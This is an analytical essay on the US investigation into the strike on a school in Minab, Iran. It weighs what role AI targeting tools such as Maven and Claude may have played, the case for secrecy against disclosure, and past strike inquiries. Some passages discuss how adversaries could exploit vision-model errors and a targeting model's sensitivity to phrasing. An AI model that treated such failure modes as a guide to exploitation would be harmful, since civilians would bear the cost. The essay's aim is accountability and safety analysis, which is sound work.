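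A US official offered another explanation, saying that the strike clearly needed a thorough investigation by someone unconnected to the agencies involved, and that this investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The argument is partly convincing, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been assessing the results of its own mistake. The Dutch munitions experts had a similar conflict of interest after the accident in Mali. However, the third stage does not assign fault, and one of Cohen's sources said that the two inquiries could have run in parallel. The outside general could have used the DIA's analysis as evidence and asked someone else to check it.

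The official also attributed the delay after April to the need to look further into failures going back years. A careful inquiry can take that long, as the Dutch Safety Board's did after the Mali accident. But the Pentagon has been faster with other mistaken strikes. After a missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The Pentagon could have done the same here while the general continued to study the causes.

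Secrecy inside the military may have had more immediate consequences. CNN's sources said that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, even though commanders still planning strikes could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. The sources expected the inquiry to help determine fault, which makes it an accountability investigation. No report mentions a parallel safety investigation, which could have warned those commanders to check every target whose imagery was old before approving it.

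In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. According to Crust News's summary, the report had been nearly finished for months. The Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報) carried the same news in *美國五角大樓擬將伊朗學校致命空襲調查報告推遲至中期選舉後* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published the report by 26 November, so the election cannot fully explain the delay.

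### The findings of the UN mission

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September, and the UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled a discussion of its report for the 21st. According to the main conclusions quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or civilian property. That standard of proof is lower than the one a criminal conviction requires.

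The mission concluded that the US had aimed at the building but had not checked thoroughly enough to learn that it was a school. It rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. The Pentagon also reportedly found that the weapon hit the target its planners had chosen. In March, US officials described the failure to check as a common human error, but the mission called it "beyond mere negligence" and said that the US had acted recklessly.

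That conclusion depends on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, which is legally unsettled, and on facts that the Pentagon holds. If senior commanders saw the warnings and chose to ignore them, the case for recklessness is much stronger. If the warnings were in a database field that the approving officers never opened, the failure would be more the organisation's than any one person's.

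The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, which makes the mission hard to dismiss as an ally of Tehran. Publishing the US inquiry would be a better response, because it could show which of the mission's inferences were wrong.

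Legal scholar Crootof (2026) predicted in April that the US would eventually describe the strike as some kind of "tragic accident". The US had called the Kunduz attack a tragic incident and the Kabul strike a tragic mistake. That label would not settle whether the attackers skipped a check they could have made.

### Records that could settle AI's role

Investigators could resolve much of the dispute with records of where the target came from, what reviewers saw and how long they had. The table lists the records to look for, assuming Maven and the connected databases saved them.

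| Question | Records needed | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maven propose the school? | The full history of the target entry, Maven's detections, proposals and rankings, and Claude's complete inputs and outputs | Whether a person or the software first nominated the building, and whether the software later moved it up the list |
| What did reviewers see? | The display log, the date of each image, every warning and who dismissed it, and requests for newer images | Whether the age of the data was visible, and whether anyone tried to verify the target |
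| How long did they have? | The times at which each reviewer received, opened and approved the target, and the number of other targets waiting | Whether a proper check was possible, and whether reviewers used the time available |

An entry that predates Maven would show that the software did not originate the target, but the software could still have contributed to the strike. If Claude had summarised a file on the compound and left out a sentence about the age of the imagery, the summary's readers would have missed a reason to check a target that a person had chosen. Investigators would need both the full file and the summary to notice the omission.

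The display log matters most for the reported warnings, because it would show whether an officer had to click away a red message or the warning was only a date in a column that most users keep hidden. If commanders dismissed a clear message, investigators should ask who told them to hurry. If the interface hid the date, they should also question Palantir's engineers and the officials who approved the design.

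Published figures don't show how much time reviewers had for each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but staff can review many targets at once and start before the war. Suppose 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day for the last two days before the war. They would have 480 working hours for 1,000 targets, or about 29 minutes per target. If two people had to check every target, each would have about 14 minutes for it. With 100 reviewers, these times would be five times as long. The senators also noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so the first targets should have been easier to check than those chosen later. Only the time stamps for this target would show whether anyone used those weeks to check it.

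The evidence may already be harder to obtain. On 9 March, while investigators were still gathering preliminary findings, the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to move oversight of Maven to its chief AI office within 30 days. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose work the investigators were examining, had held part of that oversight. Trump had also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. These orders would not necessarily destroy any evidence, but a replay requires the version of Claude that ran on 28 February, and technicians could remove it from the classified networks before anyone made a sealed copy.

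To prove that Maven did not propose the school as a target, the Pentagon would need Maven's complete logs. It could check them against the separate records of the DIA's database and of the system that sent the coordinates to the missile's launch crew. A public statement that AI was not involved would be weak evidence without an explanation of how investigators had checked.

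## The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

By June 2026, officials in Congress and the Pentagon feared that the Trump administration would classify the Minab report to keep it from the public. In *Pentagon*, an NBC News article, Kube and Tsirkin quoted Senator Mark Kelly, a member of the Armed Services Committee, as saying, "Of course they are going to try to classify the report." Governments can have both good and bad reasons for withholding the same page of an accident report.

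### Which reasons US law accepts

Officials may want to protect intelligence sources, details of a weapon's performance, witnesses who spoke in confidence or a vendor's trade secrets. They may worry that an enemy could trigger the same failure on purpose. They may also fear lawsuits or embarrassment.

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules for classifying information. The rules were still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement by ISOO, the office that oversees classification. An official may classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories and its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify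 it. Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection.

The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, so the limits in the order apply to it too.

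| Reason for withholding | Does US law accept it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sources | Yes | The order has a category for intelligence activities, sources and methods. |
| Weapon performance | Yes | The order covers weapons systems and the capabilities of systems. |
| A failure an enemy could trigger | Yes | The order covers vulnerabilities of systems related to national security. |
| Witnesses' confidentiality | Partly | Exemption 5 covers statements under the safety privilege, and Exemption 6 protects personal details. |
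| Vendors' trade secrets | Yes, against public requests | Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. |
| Legal liability | Not by itself | The order forbids concealing violations of law, but Exemption 5 protects lawyers' advice. |
| Embarrassment | No | The order forbids it. |

The ban on classifying information to hide errors is weaker than it looks because it concerns the official's motive. An official may still classify an embarrassing passage because publishing it would be dangerous. Almost any finding about how a model fails could count as a vulnerability, so after an accident involving AI, an official who wants to avoid embarrassment will usually have a lawful reason to classify the findings.

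Officials can also delay a report without classifying it. Exemption 5 protects drafts and internal deliberations, so officials may find it easier to withhold a report that is still awaiting approval.

The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge improper classification, and they can appeal to a panel of senior officials. Members of the public can request a declassification review and appeal to the same panel. But the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. The procedure is therefore unlikely to be much help to someone who wants to know soon after an accident whether a targeting system is safe.

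### The case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy is most persuasive when the accident was caused by an input that fooled a model. It has four premises:

1. A useful report has to describe what fooled the model.
2. An enemy who reads the description can fool the model again on purpose.
3. Other systems use the same model, and the military cannot withdraw them all.
4. The resulting harm would outweigh what the public gains from the description.

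Engineers need a full description of the fault to correct it, but the public can learn a lot without one. A public report on Kwik's drones could state that the software had mistaken civilians in local dress for fighters, that several platoons had reported deaths, and that nobody had connected the reports. It could leave out the pattern and the camera angle.

How much an enemy gains from learning of a model's error depends on the kind of error. If a model mistakes military trucks for buses when their roofs carry a certain pattern, an enemy can paint that pattern on its trucks. If the model mistakes civilians for fighters, fighters can't use the error to hide, so the case for secrecy is weaker. But an enemy might still use the error to provoke strikes on civilians, or work out which features the model relies on and change them on its own equipment.

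The enemy may also know about the failure already. Iran, for example, knew without a Pentagon report that the building in Minab was a school. But an enemy that sees a failure may not know its cause. If investigators ran thousands of tests to isolate the pattern and angle that caused it, publishing the results would save the enemy that work.

A vendor may build the same vision model into a drone, a ground vehicle and the cameras around a base, so a flaw in the model can affect all of them, while a flaw in the design of one missile mostly concerns that missile. Researchers have found that images altered to fool one model often fool others trained on similar data. A report on one crash could therefore endanger equipment that was not involved in it, and officials may not know how much equipment is at risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats even how to count incidents as unsettled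 when one model causes harm across many deployments. However, when more systems share a fault, more users need to be warned about it.

Even an accident without a technical fault can reveal a weakness. If an enemy learned that planners relied on database entries several years old, it could move its forces into buildings listed as civilian. This danger would last only until someone updated the entries.

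These points justify withholding details of how to cause a failure while that failure remains possible, but not withholding the number of deaths, the missed warnings or the fact that AI was involved.

### Publishing once the fault is fixed

Security researchers who find a flaw in software have long tended to report it privately to the maker and publish the dangerous details later. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to issue a fix. If they do so in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. In 2025 it also began naming the affected product, without technical details, within about a week of reporting a flaw.

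A military could similarly announce soon after an accident that a type of drone had misidentified civilians and that it had restricted the drone's use. It could publish the technical cause after correcting the model. The US classification order already allows this, because an official who classifies information must first try to set a date or event that will end the secrecy. That event could be installing the corrected model on the last affected drone. If the official can't set an earlier date, secrecy normally lasts ten years and can last up to 25.

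The comparison with software is imperfect because military equipment can take longer to update. Suppose an army has 400 drones with the fault and can update 20 a week. After 90 days, about 140 would still have it. Waiting to publish until every drone is updated would be safer, but it would let the slowest militaries keep faults secret the longest. If an outside body could extend the deadline when the army had good reason for the delay, the army would still be under some pressure to finish, and publication would not expose the drones still waiting for the update.

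Some faults have no known fix, because a trained model has no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining may leave the error in place or introduce another, and checking that a rare error is gone takes thousands of tests. A promise to publish the details after the fault is fixed could therefore keep them secret permanently. The military could instead stop using the model for tasks in which the fault matters, announce the restriction, and review at fixed intervals whether the details still need protection. The announcement could still help an enemy identify the fault, since an enemy who learns that certain drones no longer fly over snow can guess why.

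Software researchers can publish a flaw without the maker's consent if the maker does nothing about it. After a military accident, however, the same ministry may find the fault, correct it and decide whether to publish. Nobody outside the ministry would know if it missed a deadline for disclosure. A standing accident board with access to the technical findings could hold the ministry to that deadline.

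Unlike users of faulty software, who can often turn it off, civilians living under a faulty drone can do nothing about it. Delaying publication is therefore much easier to defend if the military stops the dangerous use immediately.

### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure can make five claims:

1. Other users of a model can avoid a fault only if they hear about it.
2. Courts and legislators cannot hold people accountable for events they know nothing about.
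3. Victims need the facts to obtain redress.
4. Citizens cannot consent to the military use of AI without knowing how it fails.
5. If a state stays silent, people will hear its enemy's account instead.

**Learning.** *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds that inconsistent reporting makes AI incidents hard to compare and limits what the field can learn from them. It also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Users are more likely to recognise a failure if they know it has happened elsewhere. A military could instead warn other users in confidence. That may be enough for its own units and close allies, but the military may not know everyone who uses the model, especially if the vendor also sells it to civilians.

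**Accountability.** Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called on the United States to publish the Minab findings and on Congress to examine the role of AI in targeting. But a state's duty to investigate war crimes does not oblige it to publish the findings, and legislators can read secret reports in closed sessions, provided they receive them. According to Kube and Tsirkin's source, Central Command had completed its investigation by June, yet the lawmakers who oversee the Pentagon had received no details of the results.

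Disclosure makes it easier for victims to claim redress. Human Rights Watch notes that a state responsible for violating the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. Victims who don't know which state attacked them don't know where to direct a claim. However, disclosure doesn't guarantee redress, because a government can publish a report and still pay nothing. Governments can also pay victims without publishing a report.

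**Consent.** The introduction to Obama's order states that democratic principles require the government to inform Americans of its activities. Opponents of disclosure may answer that voters elect representatives to oversee secret matters for them. This is a good answer for an informant's name or a sensor's range. It is less convincing on whether software should help choose targets at all, because to form an informed opinion, voters need to know how often such systems fail, and how.

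Credibility is one argument for disclosure. In September 2026, while the Pentagon was withholding its report, Iran's state broadcaster published an account of the investigation. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that the US had known within hours that its forces were responsible. The delay in releasing the report also drew coverage. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quoted a policy analyst who suspected that the administration didn't want to remind voters of the deaths before the midterm elections.

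An enemy can also misuse an honest report by quoting its worst passages and ignoring the rest. Some people won't believe the Pentagon whatever it publishes. Even so, if it publishes a report with evidence, journalists and foreign governments can check the enemy's version against it.

### Kunduz

Three past strikes show how these arguments have applied in practice. None is known to have resulted from an AI error, so they are better evidence on the ordinary reasons for secrecy than on the argument about copied failures.

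On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz for half an hour. The US commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, announced the key findings of the investigation on 25 November. US Central Command published a redacted report on 29 April 2016, almost seven months after the attack. According to CENTCOM (2016), the command's press release, the investigation included more than 3,000 pages of documentary evidence, much of it classified. The command withheld classified information and the names of the service members, some of whom were still in sensitive or deployable units.

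*Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (Hickman, 2016) describes the attack in detail despite its redactions. The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes, fired 211 rounds and never compared its location with the list of protected sites. Most redactions carry a code that gives the legal reason. For example, "1.4a" stands for military plans, weapons systems and operations, and covers the types of ammunition. Another code marks legal advice.

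Hickman's report describes the equipment in a way that is a useful model for AI. It discloses that a critical communications system failed on the flight to Kunduz, and that the crew's response to a threat from the ground made it harder to locate targets precisely, but it leaves out the technical details. By the time the report appeared, the command was loading the list of protected sites onto aircraft before take-off, so crews depended less on communications in flight. The command had therefore corrected part of the weakness before publishing the full account, much as a software company fixes a flaw before disclosing it.

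Releasing only the unclassified summary would have left out an important finding. In that summary, Hickman wrote that several commands had failed to apply the rules of engagement and follow tactical guidance. In the version originally marked secret, he wrote that they had failed to apply the rules, the guidance "and/or the Law of Armed Conflict". Those words reveal no source or weapon. The release also included Campbell's memo rejecting some of Hickman's general findings as unrelated to the direct cause, so readers could see that the convening authority had changed the outcome.

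The command also published testimony. According to the Geographical Imaginations blog post *‘Acceptable CIVCAS is 0’*, the release contained redacted interviews with people who had cleared and carried out the strike. RFE/RL (2016), a US-funded broadcaster, reported that troops had described chaos and confusion. These witnesses had not testified under the safety privilege, so the release did not break any promise of confidentiality made under it.

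Publication allowed others to dispute the official conclusions. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* acknowledged that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It did not call this a war crime, on the grounds that the term is typically reserved for intentional acts. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called that reasoning "simply wrong as a matter of law", according to an article archived by News Sniffer. The investigation counted at least 30 deaths, while MSF counted 42. CENTCOM admitted that nobody had independently verified the numbers.

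The victims did not get the report any earlier than the public. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) received a two-hour oral briefing the day before the report appeared online, but could not read it until its release. By then, US officials had made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families.

None of these accounts describes any harm from the publication. This is limited evidence that publication was harmless, because the redactions may have prevented harm, and the military might keep any damage to an intelligence source secret. But officials who want to use Kunduz as an argument against publishing redacted reports would need to give an example of such harm.

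### Kabul

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul that analysts had wrongly linked to the Islamic State. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the victims' relatives. The Pentagon at first reported that it had prevented an attack. It acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published evidence against its account.

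Central Command completed an investigation within about a week and a half of the strike but didn't publish it. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then led a separate review and summarised its findings for reporters on 3 November. According to the defence publication Janes, he recommended measures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how units check for civilians before a strike. He found no violation of law, according to *Pentagon*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News. The review was still classified in January 2023, so the public couldn't check how he reached that conclusion.

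Journalists obtained more through lawsuits. Savage (2021) argued in *I am suing CentCom for aerial footage* that the strike was a promising case because the government had already declassified so much about it. In January 2022 the command released about 25 minutes of video (The Hill, *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians*). A second lawsuit produced 66 partially redacted pages of the unpublished investigation (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Khan v. US Department of Defense*).

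Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, reported the contents of the investigation pages more than 16 months after the strike. Said had told the public that confirmation bias was important, and the pages showed how it had worked. Analysts thought a package contained explosives because of its "careful handling and size", and they interpreted an "erratic route" as an attempt to avoid surveillance. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker who had been collecting a laptop, driving colleagues and loading water. An instructor or an engineer who labels training images could learn more from these examples than from the words "confirmation bias" alone.

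The same examples could help an enemy, because they reveal which behaviour makes analysts suspicious. This is probably the best argument for having withheld the pages. But Khan's report and the other reports on the release don't mention an enemy using them this way. The clearest effect of the release was to embarrass officials. Analysts had concluded within three hours that the strike had killed at least three children, yet the command said later that day that it had "no indications at this time" of civilian casualties. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, called it "righteous".

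The pages were also incomplete, mentioning a surveillance drone outside military control but not what it had seen. The Times confirmed that the CIA operated the drone and that it had observed children moments before the impact. The classification order is meant to protect facts like the CIA's involvement, but without that fact readers could not tell that one part of the government had information that might have stopped the strike.

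Disclosure didn't bring prompt redress. By January 2023, none of Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received money from the US government for the strike. In August 2022, a lawyer for the relatives had said that only 11 of the 144 people the government had promised to help had reached the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

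### Hawija

In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. For more than four years, the Dutch government did not reveal that its aircraft had carried out the attack, citing the safety of its operations and personnel. It acknowledged responsibility in November 2019, after the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC had identified the Netherlands.

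A commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager published its findings in January 2025, almost ten years after the strike. It criticised the defence ministry for relying heavily on American information about the target and for giving parliament incorrect and incomplete information.

The Dutch government's concern for its pilots was reasonable while they were still flying over Iraq and Syria. There appears to be no public record of anyone harming them or their families because of the disclosure, but the Dutch F-16s had gone home by 2019, so the danger may have passed. That concern would justify waiting until the mission ended, at the end of 2018, to name the country responsible, but it would not justify concealing the civilian deaths from parliament, because the government could have reported them without identifying a pilot. In the meantime, survivors in Hawija did not know which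 government to ask for compensation.

The American information made it harder for the Dutch to be open, because a state that publishes an ally's intelligence may receive less of it in future. The US order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information damages national security. If two allies use the same AI model and both follow such a rule, each can refuse to publish details of a failure because part of the evidence belongs to the other.

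## Reporting corrective action and checking that it was taken

An army can publish an honest account of an accident and still keep using the faulty software. Outsiders therefore need to know what the army changed, when, and who checked the change. To turn failures into changes, Kwik proposes repeated legal reviews of a weapon and continuous assessment by the units that use it.

### Reviewing a weapon again after it fails

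Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. Many militaries conduct this review once, shortly before they adopt the weapon. Some repeat it if the weapon changes. US rules on autonomous weapons, for example, call for a new review if a variant's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

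Such a rule might never apply to the drones in Kwik's hypothetical case, because their software had contained the fault from the start and only the army's knowledge had changed. Kwik would therefore let reports from the field reopen the review. Every approval would be provisional, reviewers would collect data on the weapon's use without waiting for complaints, and new restrictions would take effect immediately.

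One objection is that an army would be using weapons without a final assurance that they are lawful. Kwik accepts that this tension will probably never disappear, but replies that many lawyers read Article 36 as covering only a weapon's normal expected use, judged at the time of the review. Software companies and drug regulators already treat approval as open to revision.

A renewed legal review would probably take longer than the month in which the drones killed the civilians, so units have to act before the lawyers finish it.

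### From the first report to the return to service

Kwik's proposals can be put in order and extended to cover the weapon's return, which gives six steps: report, warn other units, restrict or suspend the weapon, fix it, retest it, and return it to service.

In the drone case, each platoon leader would report a wrongful death to headquarters even if the cause looked like an isolated malfunction. Headquarters would compare the reports, pass them to the legal reviewers, and warn every unit whose equipment runs the same algorithm.

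Until engineers found the cause, commanders could ground the drones or use them only to intercept enemy counterattacks where no local civilians were present. Legal reviewers could later ban the drones from regions where people commonly wear such clothing.

The targeting adviser shows why a fix can be too narrow. Once engineers discovered that the language model inferred urgency from officers' phrasing, the army could tell officers to avoid certain words. But a model that detects urgency may also detect anger or enthusiasm and change its answers in other ways. Kwik thinks it would be most prudent to retire the system and test how it responds to a range of emotions.

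Testers who did not build the fix should then test the system on roughly 3,000 varied scenes, the number needed to rule out an error that occurs once in 1,000 scenes. They should also repeat the original tests in case retraining has introduced new errors.

The army must still monitor the corrected drones in the field after they return to service, but this cannot replace the retest because relevant cases would accumulate too slowly. If the fleet classifies 50 people a day, 3,000 classifications take 60 days. But if only one person in 20 wears the pattern and appears at the critical angle, collecting 3,000 relevant cases would take more than three years, and somebody would have to check each one.

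All this takes a lot of resources. Kwik concedes that tracking civilian harm after every attack may tie up surveillance aircraft that commanders need elsewhere. States could reduce the burden by requiring manufacturers to build monitoring into their systems.

### One set of findings in four versions

The people who need to act on an inquiry's findings do not all need the same details. A layered report gives each group a version it can use. For the drones, the versions might look like this:

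| Version | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full, for commanders, engineers and legal reviewers | The pattern and angle, all test results, the affected software versions, and who decided what | Confidential statements to a safety board |
| For cleared legislators and inspectors | Every finding, including any that the convening authority rejected, and the evidence that each correction works | The identities of intelligence sources and confidential witnesses |
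| For allied users | The pattern and angle, the affected versions, the temporary restrictions and the retest results | Intelligence and findings about individuals |
| Public | The harm, the type of cause, the action taken and its deadline | The pattern and angle, and other details that would help an enemy |

Each finding should have the same number in every version of the report. If the public version skips from finding 3 to finding 5, readers can see that something is missing, and the army can give the legal reason where finding 4 would have been. An inspector should also compare the versions, because a summary can soften a conclusion, as the unclassified summary on Kunduz did.

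With a layered report, each extra copy that describes the trigger makes a leak more likely. Legislators who read a secret version may also be unable to tell voters what is wrong with it.

### A public summary of the drone case

The public version could be short. With invented dates and numbers, it might read:

> Between 1 and 30 June, the army's autonomous drones killed nine civilians in five attacks. The drones' image-recognition software mistook them for fighters. Tests before deployment did not cover the conditions that cause this error, and headquarters did not compare the first reports from different platoons. On 2 July the army stopped all attacks on people by drones that run this software. The manufacturer must deliver a corrected version by 30 September. The suspension will last until independent testers and the army's legal reviewers approve that version. The inspector general will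 announce by 31 October whether the manufacturer met the deadline and whether the correction works. The army is withholding the technical conditions that cause the error while any drone in service can still make it.

The army could add that the victims wore local dress. This would help residents understand the danger, but it would also help an enemy work out what triggered the accident.

Readers could compare the number of deaths with local accounts, watch for similar deaths after 2 July, and see whether the October announcement appears. They could not verify that every unit obeyed the restriction or that the corrected software works. They also could not rule out a worse explanation, such as a manager ignoring an error that a tester had seen.

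The army could publish a hash of the full report alongside the summary. If it declassified the report ten years later, anyone could use the hash to check that nobody had changed the text. Until then, the public would depend on the inspector general, who would need access to the logs and test results.

### The annual casualty report

The United States has several checks of this kind for civilian harm in general. A 2018 law requires the Defense Department to report every year on civilian casualties from its operations. Airwars noted in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) that few other militaries publish anything similar.

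*2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the department's report on 2025, released in late August 2026. In the report, the department acknowledged killing 153 civilians and injuring 243 in 2025, and admitted nine further deaths for the first time. All 153 died in three attacks in Yemen: 80 at a port, 68 at a detention centre and five in Sanaa.

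Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military, and its counts of at least 84 deaths at the port and three or four in Sanaa were close to the official ones. The larger disagreement is over incidents the department has not accepted. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the same campaign. An unnamed official quoted in The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) said 15 more attacks in Yemen were still under review. The department also counted no civilians among the more than 120 people it killed in 2025 in strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs.

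The annual report is useful for confirming that particular attacks killed civilians, but it comes late, and the Minab strike could appear in the report on 2026 at the earliest. Even a complete count would not show whether a software error had recurred, because the assessments behind such counts have not included a check for one. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that its researchers had reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

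### The inspector general's report

In August 2022, the Defense Department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported that the department had not fully met any of the objectives.

Work had been going better in February 2025, when inspectors judged six or seven objectives (the report gives both figures) mostly complete and the rest partly complete. That month, two senior officials proposed abolishing or shrinking much of the programme. By April 2026 the defense secretary had not announced a decision, but many offices had already stopped work. The committee in charge had not met since December 2024. The Army had stopped funding a shared database where every command would have recorded civilian harm and the lessons from it. The database was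 the closest US equivalent to the reporting channel missing in Kwik's drone case, although users who tested it had found it unusable at that stage.

The inspector general sorts recommendations into three groups. A recommendation is "unresolved" if officials have not agreed to act or proposed anything that would solve the problem. It is "resolved" once they agree to it or propose a suitable alternative, and "closed" only when inspectors have verified the change. A military could therefore truthfully describe its drone problem as resolved when the manufacturer had only agreed to retrain the model, so outsiders need to check whether the recommendation is closed.

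Both recommendations in the May report were unresolved. One was for the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, to give commands sample guidance and training based on past incidents. The other was for the department's policy office to produce a plan to comply with the laws on civilian harm. Under Secretary Elbridge Colby replied that the department already complied, because it had appointed a responsible official and still had full-time staff at the legally required Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The inspectors answered that the law also gives the official and the centre specific tasks.

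The inspectors had trouble checking the department's claims. Offices reported their own progress in a tracking tool, which a policy official admitted was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had verified what the commands reported, but officials had refused to let the inspectors see the tool. The drone summary promises that an inspector general will confirm the correction, but that promise would mean little under these conditions.

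Two of the plan's unfinished actions matter particularly for AI. The Joint Staff had not set common standards for how certain the intelligence must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. Without such standards, it is hard to decide what confidence score a targeting model should have to reach. The Joint Staff had also not given the teams that assess civilian harm a standard list of questions, which could include whether software had proposed or ranked the target.

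A former chief of harm assessments at the Center of Excellence called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage to the programme, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, written by a staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, mentions concerns about the inspector general's political independence but finds that many of the report's conclusions match the organisation's own research. If the inspectors did favour the department, their criticisms of it are more credible.

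### The loss of staff

Central Command reportedly cut its civilian-harm team from about ten people to one, according to The Intercept's unnamed official and Just Security, though both may have the figure from the same source. The figure is consistent with the inspector general's broader finding that commands lost or reassigned many of these staff. The Center of Excellence shrank from nearly 40 people to seven. The department lost people who could have told it whether its corrections were working, as it did with the cuts to weapons testing that GAO described.

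The plan was also short of money. In 2024 the department estimated that it would need $72.8 million for the plan. Congress provided $11.6 million for the 2026 financial year, and the department appears to have requested no dedicated money for 2027.

In May 2026, Admiral Cooper told senators that Central Command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing them, and that only the Minab case matched a US strike. A weekend seems very short for a thorough review of nearly 40 reports, given that the command reportedly still had 15 cases from Yemen to decide more than a year after the strikes there. It may, however, have been able to rule out some of the Iran reports quickly by comparing them with its strike records.

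### The Senate's attempt to withhold travel funds

In June 2026, senators from both parties tried to use the annual defence bill to force the release of the Minab findings. The AP reported that the Senate version would limit the defense secretary's office to 25 per cent of its travel funds until the Pentagon submitted several unredacted investigations, with supporting documents, into the Minab strike and three attacks in Yemen (see also Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill and sent it to the full Senate.

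The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) had not become law by 8 December 2026.

Even if it became law, the measure would have a limited effect. The department would send the investigations to the House and Senate armed services committees, not to the public. The committees could learn whether investigators had examined Maven's role and what they had recommended. But the department could release the travel money by handing over the documents, even if it had carried out none of the recommendations. A stronger condition would also require an inspector to confirm that the most urgent recommendations had been carried out.

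### Maven in Somalia

Because official reports do not record AI's role, outsiders have tried to infer it from casualty counts. In November 2026, Airwars published a study by Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. That date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, to which the last row adds a simple division:

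| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also rose. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

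The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The rounded figures correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes before Maven and at least 31 of 153 afterwards. If the underlying risk had not changed and the strikes were independent of one another, a difference at least this large would occur roughly one time in four.

The study also cannot separate Maven's effects from those of other changes. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a requirement of near certainty before a strike. That alone could have led to more strikes and deaths. Nobody outside the US government knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven, and the study has no comparison group of similar strikes without it. The Intercept, which published the study with Airwars, acknowledged that other factors contributed and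 called it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough number of cases.

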